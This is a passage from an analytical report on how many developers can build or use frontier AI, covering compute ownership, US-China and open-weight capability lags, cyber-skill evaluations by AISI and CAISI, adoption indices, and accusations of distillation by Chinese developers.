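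Some of these estimates rest on much better evidence than others. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how that is converted into a number of chips using the power each type draws. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The figure for Anthropic, by contrast, depends mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its competitor, wrote for investors. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI and other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

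Who owns AI chips is a poor guide to who builds frontier models. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of theirs. Developers can also rent chips from rivals. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips.

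Even a list of chip users is an imperfect guide to who can build frontier models. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, which doesn't help train the next model. Meta had nearly as many chips as Anthropic, but its best model in mid-2026 was clearly weaker. The list also leaves out the Chinese developers, several of which have produced strong models with far less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that share had been falling.

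### Why a final training run understates the cost

The example with three budgets treats the price of the final run as the full price of building a model, but in Cottier's GPT-3 estimates, a project cost about four times as much as its final run. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, and other laboratories show the same pattern. Developers need these experiments partly to find out whether an algorithm that works in a small model still works in a large one.

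If the whole project costs four times the final run, the $100 million developer can afford a final run of only $25 million. This lengthens its wait for X by ln 4 / ln *r* years, or about 15 months if the price falls 3-fold a year and four months if it falls 60-fold.

Followers also bear this expense, even though they learn a good deal from the leaders. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less training compute. But MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese followers, still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, apparently because published results leave a lot to work out. Even a developer that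 understood every new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader kept moving ahead.

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI thinks a developer with a tenfold compute disadvantage probably can't fully close the gap through cleverness, copying or training on rivals' outputs, although training on rivals' outputs may shrink it several-fold. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their work. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China.

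The best reason to doubt that a falling price will by itself bring many new developers to the frontier is the cost of a continuing research programme, which matters more than the price of one old model. To stay near the frontier, a developer has to pay for that programme again with each generation of models, at the scale the leaders have set.

### The gap between the United States and China

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2026, Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

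Other measures make the gap look almost trivial. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* cited a research institute's finding that Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7%. The two claims may be compatible. That same month, the best American score on Epoch AI's index was 161.3 and the best Chinese score was 153.2, a difference of 5%. But Epoch AI estimates that the frontier had been advancing by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the eight-point gap represents about seven months of progress. The percentage also depends on the index's zero point, which is arbitrary. Months are more useful for estimating how soon a second country will have a given capability.

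Wang also writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. Epoch AI's ownership figures suggest an even larger ratio, since the five American cloud companies alone held about 14 times as much as all Chinese companies, although Chinese developers can rent chips abroad. At the lower ratio, if each country put the same proportion of its compute into its best model and the compute needed for a given capability fell only 3-fold a year, China would trail by ln 7 / ln 3 years, or about 21 months. The gap has not been that long at any time since 2023. So either the compute needed has been falling much faster than 3-fold a year, or Chinese developers have gained a lot from American work, or, probably, both.

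The gap may change. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought it was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding China's own chip production. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said it may be widening. In the longer term, China could catch up in making chips, while American developers could use their best models to speed up their research.

The gap between two countries compares only the best model in each, so it doesn't measure how many developers either country has. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. If one of the Chinese developers fails, the gap may not change.

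### How many developers are within a year of the frontier?

Scores for individual developers come closest to answering the question. The table uses each developer's highest score on Epoch AI's index among models released by June 2026. It converts the gap between that score and the leader's into months, at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best-scoring model | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
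| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 1 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 11 |

By this measure, nine developers were within a year of the frontier in mid-2026, five of them American and four Chinese. A stricter test is whether a developer has matched the best model of a year earlier. Seven had passed GPT-5's score of 150.0 by August, a year after its release, and DeepSeek and xAI were just below it. Each score is uncertain by several points, so those two may well have matched GPT-5. For the same reason, the order of the developers from Google down is unreliable.

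By December 2026 the same test was harder, because developers now had to match GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025 and which scored 154.7. Among the models in the table, only those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google beat it, while Meta's fell short by less than a point. But the other developers had another half-year to improve. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, scored slightly above Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, though well below it on Humanity's Last Exam. November's estimates of a six-to-nine-month gap also imply that the best Chinese developer was still within a year of the frontier, but they don't show whether all four Chinese developers were.

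Competition at the frontier is closer than it used to be. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. For late 2026, the best-supported count is two or three developers at the frontier (OpenAI, Anthropic and probably Google DeepMind) and seven to nine at or within a year of it. The larger count could be as low as five if xAI and most of the Chinese developers have fallen further behind. It could also be somewhat higher, since Microsoft and Amazon have enormous numbers of chips and Epoch AI doesn't know how large their own frontier projects are. Both counts cover developers with finished models of that quality. Some of these models may owe part of their quality to training on a rival's outputs, so fewer developers may have been able to reach that level alone.

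## How is the ability to use advanced AI measured?

Nobody keeps a list of who can query or run a strong AI model, so analysts estimate the ability to use AI indirectly. Some measure the lag between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in one that anyone can download. This lag tracks R, the number of actors who can run and alter a model near the frontier. Others measure adoption, usually as the share of a population that has recently used an AI product. Adoption is easier to compare across countries, but the figures combine users of the best models with users of very weak ones.

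### Looking back and looking forward

For example, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026. The first publicly available closed model to score that high, Claude Fable 5.1, came out 64 days earlier, so that was Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro.

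A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Raschka gives release-day lags of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Release days are when the lag is shortest, so an average over every day in the period would be longer.

Let *F*(*t*) be the best score of any closed model available by date *t*, and *O*(*t*) the best score of any open-weight model. Then

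- backward lag = *t* − (the first date on which *F* reached *O*(*t*))
- forward lag = (the first date on which *O* reaches *F*(*t*)) − *t*

The backward lag measures how long ago the leader reached the capability that people can download today. The forward lag measures how long it will be until people can download what today's leader can do. Policymakers usually want to know the forward lag, but only the backward lag is known at the time. On 3 December the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows when an open-weight model will reach that score.

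The two lags are equal only if catching up takes as long at the new level as it did at the old one. Figures from *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, show how they can differ. They are based on data from METR, a research group that estimates the length of task an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Open models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. Closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months was 0.8 of a doubling, and the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. Open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would reach the best closed model's existing task length in 0.8 × 3.9, or about 3.1 months. If their doubling time slowed to eight months, they would need 6.4 months.

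If the same two trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year, but there is good reason to distrust such projections. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) fitted a line to the backward lag on Artificial Analysis's main index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero on 3 December. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because he had repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index.

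### Epoch AI's estimates

The most cited figures come from Epoch AI, which uses its own Capabilities Index. It put the lag at three months, or about 7 index points, in October 2025 and at four months, or 8 points, in May 2026.

Epoch AI's May estimate is the average of the daily lags from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date.

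The estimated lag depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI randomly resamples its benchmark results many times and recalculates the scores each time. An open-weight model counts as caught up with an older leader if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is lenient because a model can pass it even if it is probably still worse. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

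Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On 28 May, Kimi K2.6 still scored below a closed model that was more than six months old, although the scores are close enough that it might have been as good.

Six months also fits the 8-point gap better, since the frontier usually takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Four months is best read as the shortest lag reasonably compatible with the data. Six months seems the better central guess for estimating when a capability will be available for download.

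The October figure is an average over almost three years, from January 2023, while the May figure covers only five months, so the timing of one or two releases could change it. The rise from three months to four therefore doesn't show that the gap was widening. According to Mozilla, the gap on Epoch AI's index had fallen to five points by 1 September.

### Why other estimates range from two months to eight

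Two government bodies have run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its results in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in the summer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page also lists studies with estimates for narrower skills, including reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

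| Estimate | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available each day | General index | 4 months (6 on the strict test) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Several domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4–7 months |
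| Mozilla, September 2026 | Trend across models | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models tested | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

Some of the spread comes from who chose the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On CAISI's tests, it was about as capable as GPT-5, then eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of nine benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, to check that it was running the model properly.

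CAISI combines the results with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

*p*ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the grid of successes and failures. CAISI gives the five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) equal weight, then rescales the abilities so that 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so Opus's odds of solving a typical task were about three times DeepSeek's.

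The separate results show where the difference arises:

| Test | Public? | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Yes | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | No | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Partly | 63% | 46% |

One explanation is that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests. Epoch AI thinks developers of open-weight models generally do this more aggressively than developers of closed models, and gives this as a reason its own estimate may be too short. Another explanation is difficulty, since the private tests in the table are much harder. Both models score close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap. CAISI's results can't separate the two explanations, and both are probably partly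 right.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for all of history, because each benchmark suits only models from a particular period. An old test makes today's models look equal when they aren't, while a new one may be so hard that models from two years ago all score near zero. An index that links many tests reduces the problem, but any lag measured with it still depends on whether the newest tests can tell the newest models apart.

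CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones. The lag it finds also measures how far open-weight models trail, but only because the Chinese models it tested were the best models with downloadable weights. If an American company released the weights of a stronger model, the open-weight lag would shrink, but CAISI's comparison would not change.

### One lag for each skill

CAISI rated GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, as equal overall to a model from the previous December and equal on cyber skills to one from February. AISI reached the same cyber result with its own tests. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as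 well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as a model released five months before it.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines that takes 32 sequential steps to take over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't at the cyber frontier even when it was released. AISI trusts these results less than its others because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

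The two kinds of test together give AISI's range of four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI measured six to ten months, so the gap narrowed on the same kind of test. AISI cautioned that the narrowing might not last, because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps.

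In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) compared Kimi K3 with the leading models on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

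A lag in months describes this situation poorly. Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 and was released only three months after Mythos Preview, yet it scored zero on the most dangerous skill. When a capability appears suddenly, open-weight models may seem close behind until the leading model gains it, and then lack it entirely until one of them gains it too.

Zhipu's GLM-5.3 apparently matched April's jump within a few months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model is strong at building complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview was when Anthropic announced it about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, so their assessment deserves some caution. Still, the timing fits AISI's backward lag of four to seven months, which would have put a match for April's jump between August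 and November.

How far GLM-5.3 lags in cyber capability depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported Zhipu's own result of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. That was slightly above the leading American models, so an analyst using only CyberGym could report no lag. But GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, according to results in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and completed 130 attack-building tasks in a six-hour test where Mythos 5 completed 247. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines cyber tests, and placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

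### The models that nobody outside can test

Each of these lags depends on which closed model is treated as the leader. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Epoch AI can include only models with enough public test results, and gives this as another reason its estimate may be too short.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders of important software. Leaving it out makes the best closed models of April 2026 look weaker than they were, and open-weight models look closer to them. Whether to leave it out depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how much better off a paying customer is than a person with a downloaded model should count only models that customers can buy. Someone estimating how long defenders have to prepare after a new capability first exists should measure from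 the first model that had it, released or not.

For R, the period also needs a defined end, which for GLM-5.3 is the day Zhipu made the weights public. Before then, Zhipu let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. Outsiders knew that the model existed, and roughly how good it was, before they could run it.

### From a downloadable model to one that people can run

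A lag measured using open-weight models of any size applies to organisations with servers, because the largest of these models don't fit on a personal computer. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 44 cards to hold the weights alone.

In August 2025, Epoch AI therefore asked how far behind the frontier a person with one such card would be. The card cost under $2,500 and could run models with up to about 40 billion weights. Epoch AI compared the best models of that size with the best models overall, using two tests of knowledge and reasoning, a general index, and a ranking based on users' votes. The models that ran on the card matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. The practical lag may be longer, because developers of small models are especially likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

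By that estimate, a capability reaches home computers at most a few months after it reaches organisations with their own servers. But the result is more than a year old, and the largest open-weight models have grown a great deal since. It is also based on scores on short questions. A model on a home computer may answer an exam question as well as last year's leading model and still be much too slow for a task that requires a hundred million tokens.

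By AISI's figures, one attempt at the long task "The Last Ones", using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at the developer's prices. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Because a cheaper attempt may fail, AISI also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. An actor who waited five months for DeepSeek's model could therefore do the same short tasks for about a forty-fifth of the price.

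The saving looks so large partly because AISI compared DeepSeek's model with an expensive one. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar overall ability, and found that DeepSeek's model cost from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the test. Open-weight models have made strong capabilities cheaper to use, but a customer who doesn't need the weights can often get a similar price from a closed model.

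### Counting users

Adoption measures are based on people's use of AI rather than on models. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, first published in November 2025, measures building AI and using it separately, with three indices. The frontier index ranks countries by how many months their best model is behind the world's best. The infrastructure index compares their data-centre capacity. The diffusion index estimates the share of each country's working-age population that uses AI.

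Microsoft starts its diffusion index with telemetry, the anonymised usage data that its software sends back. This data shows how many of the devices Microsoft can observe were used to reach an AI product. It then corrects for the devices it can't observe, such as those with other operating systems, and for people who mainly use phones. Finally, it adjusts for internet access and divides by population.

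The corrections can change the estimate considerably. Suppose a country has 10 million people of working age and 5 million personal computers, each with one user. Microsoft can observe 4 million of the computers and finds AI use on a quarter of them. If the other million are similar, 1.25 million people use AI on a computer. If 60 people use AI only on a phone for every 100 who use it on a computer, the total is 2 million, or 20% of the working-age population. If 120 do, the total is 2.75 million, or 27.5%. The telemetry is the same in both cases. Small differences between countries on the index therefore mean little, particularly where most people go online by phone, but large differences are harder to attribute to the corrections alone.

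Microsoft estimated that about 16% of the world's people used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates came first, at 64%, followed by Singapore at about 61%. The United States was 24th, at 28%.

The ranking for building AI is almost unrelated to the ranking for using it. Microsoft's frontier index listed only seven countries with models near the frontier, led by the United States and China, and neither the Emirates nor Singapore was among them. The United States and China together also had 86% of the world's data-centre capacity. The United States had the best models and the most infrastructure, but its rate of use was less than half the Emirates'.

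People in the Emirates mostly use AI products that foreign companies built. To do this they need an internet connection, some money and an interest in the product, but no chips or researchers of their own. The Emirates also builds models, such as Falcon-40B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in May 2023 for anyone to download. But Falcon-40B scored 103.5 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4, which was released two months earlier. Models like Falcon-40B can't be the reason for the high rate of use in the Emirates.

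Either index would mislead a forecaster who used it as a general measure of AI capability. Singapore ranks far above the United States on the diffusion index but does not appear on the frontier index, although most of its working-age people were already using AI.

### Any AI and the best AI

The diffusion index counts a person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who runs a hundred agents on the newest model all day. In terms of Q(*c*, *t*), adoption surveys and telemetry set *c* close to the lowest level of any product on the market, so they can't show how many people could use a model with a much higher *c*.

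Mythos Preview is an extreme example of how Q can differ from adoption. When Anthropic announced it in April 2026, Q at that level of cyber skill was a short list of approved organisations, while at least hundreds of millions of people worldwide were using AI. Adoption could have doubled that month without adding an organisation to the list. Regional bans can have a similar effect, since a country's people may use AI every day while its companies have no lawful access to Claude.

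The share of people who use AI can also be far lower than the share who could. Most of the Americans whom Microsoft counted as non-users could have opened a chatbot in a browser. The adoption rate is therefore a lower limit on how many people are able to use weak models, but it may be far too high as an estimate of how many can use the strongest ones.

People who run models on their own machines are especially hard to count. AISI notes that outsiders can run open-weight models on private systems that can't be monitored. The models' developers receive no record of who has a copy or how it is used, and Microsoft's telemetry may miss these users too. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, since one company may download it many times and never use it.

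Some analysts count tokens instead of people, which gives heavy users more weight. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. OpenAI's volume may have grown in the five months between those dates, but the comparison still shows that businesses were using open-weight models on a very large scale. It doesn't show how many businesses were using them or how hard their tasks were, since a million tokens from a small model sorting emails count the same as a million from a model searching for a flaw in an operating system.

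For many purposes, how capable the model is hardly matters. Mozilla's analysis found that open and closed models were both adequate for tasks that take a person under eight hours, while closed models were ahead on tasks of eight to 12 hours. If most of the economic benefit comes from shorter tasks, adoption is a reasonable guide to who benefits. However, adoption is a poor guide to who could do something that requires the best existing model.

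### Is the open-weight lag also a builders' lag?

Many capable developers don't publish their best model as soon as it is ready, so the open-weight lag can differ from the time other developers need to catch up with the leader. Even if the best downloadable model is four months behind, the gap between the leader and the next group of developers may be different.

Meta, for example, was for years the best-known publisher of open-weight models, but it did not release the weights of Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. In May, Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index (scores shift by a few tenths whenever Epoch AI recalculates it). Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, came out 12 days after Muse Spark and scored 151.6. At 14 points a year, the difference is about three months of progress. Anyone who judged the followers' progress from open-weight models alone would have missed this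 lead.

OpenAI is an even clearer case, because it built both models. On 5 August 2025 it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8. Two days later it released GPT-5, a closed model that scored 150.0. The nine-point difference corresponds to about eight months of progress. OpenAI could already build the stronger model, but it chose to publish the weights of a much smaller one, which Epoch AI estimates took less than a tenth as much compute to train as GPT-5.

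Raschka's comparison of countries shows that the lag does not measure how far behind a country's developers are. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the lag measured developers, American ones would be about three months behind Chinese ones, even though the models that both are trailing are American.

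The lag can also change without any change in who can build advanced AI. If Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day every day, even if they kept building excellent models. It would fall to zero the day Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, if it ever did.

The open-weight lag still puts an upper limit on how long after release the leader was the only developer to have built a model at that level, provided the publisher is not the leader itself. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after Fable 5.1's release, so by then at least one other developer had built a model that scored as high. The true delay was shorter, because Moonshot must have finished training before it published, and some developer with a closed model may have built one sooner.

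## Can the ability to use a model become the ability to build one?

It can in part. A developer can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, continue training another developer's published weights, or have AI models do some of its research. Each of these makes it cheaper to match a level that another developer has already reached. But none of them supplies the chips for a large training run, and a developer that relies on a rival's model may fall behind if it loses access. So Moonshot AI's matching Claude Fable 5.1 within 64 days doesn't show that it could have done so alone.

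### What distillation copies

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) used "distillation" in its now usual broad sense. The word used to mean a narrower method, published in 2015, in which a "student" model learned the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigned to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo 3 models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that API customers can't do this because they receive the teacher's text without the probabilities. They train the student to predict the text instead.

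In a small 2024 experiment, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They selected about 5,000 answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents to trace how training on another model's answers went from experiments like this one to routine industrial use. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the practice appeals to developers who are short of chips because they can pay for one expensive answer and reuse it many times.

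A student model can learn from its teacher how to set out a problem, check its work or use software tools. It doesn't receive the teacher's weights or training data, and small students tend to lack much of the teacher's factual knowledge. The student also can't copy the teacher's reinforcement learning, because that training has to reward the student's own attempts. The follower must generate those attempts on its own chips, which according to Lambert takes most of the compute.

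### How much compute distillation saves

DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. Epoch AI compared their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and the science test GPQA Diamond.

| Model | Weights used at each step | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
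| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7B student scored 95% as high as R1 on MATH but only 69% as high on GPQA. The smallest student scored 33.8% on GPQA, which isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The apparent savings also depend on the test. To reach a given score, the distilled models needed several times less pre-training compute on GPQA and at least a hundred times less on MATH. Epoch AI distrusted such a wide difference and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. GPT-5-mini plausibly has several times fewer weights than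 GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. These examples measure savings in training data and weights, which don't translate directly into savings in compute. Epoch AI's guess that distillation reduces compute several-fold, too little to make up for a tenfold compute gap, is therefore tentative.

If distillation cut the compute a developer needed to a quarter, one with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage. The leader can also distil its own models, including ones it has never released, and can use output probabilities that outsiders don't see.

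### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. Some of these campaigns were much larger than those reported in February.

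| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

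The seventh, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Some of the exchanges in the table had a purpose besides training. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

Three American security agencies made a stronger claim on 8 September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Some details in the advisory look doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies also wrote that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data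 from Claude Fable 5. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, given the timing. Cloutier and colleagues date Fable 5's release to June, about five weeks before Kimi K3's.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry defended distillation itself as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, as quoted by Chen and Li (2026) in the state-run Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Chinese officials had said much the same to American counterparts in July, according to AsiaOne, while offering to act if the conduct amounted to intellectual property theft. An American official told Reuters that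 Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The number of exchanges measures effort rather than benefit. Lambert judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference, but that judgment doesn't cover the 12 million in two weeks of July. He also notes that a teacher's answers sometimes make a student worse, and that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. In his later piece, he argues that distillation now contributes a smaller share of a model's performance because developers do much more reinforcement learning afterwards.

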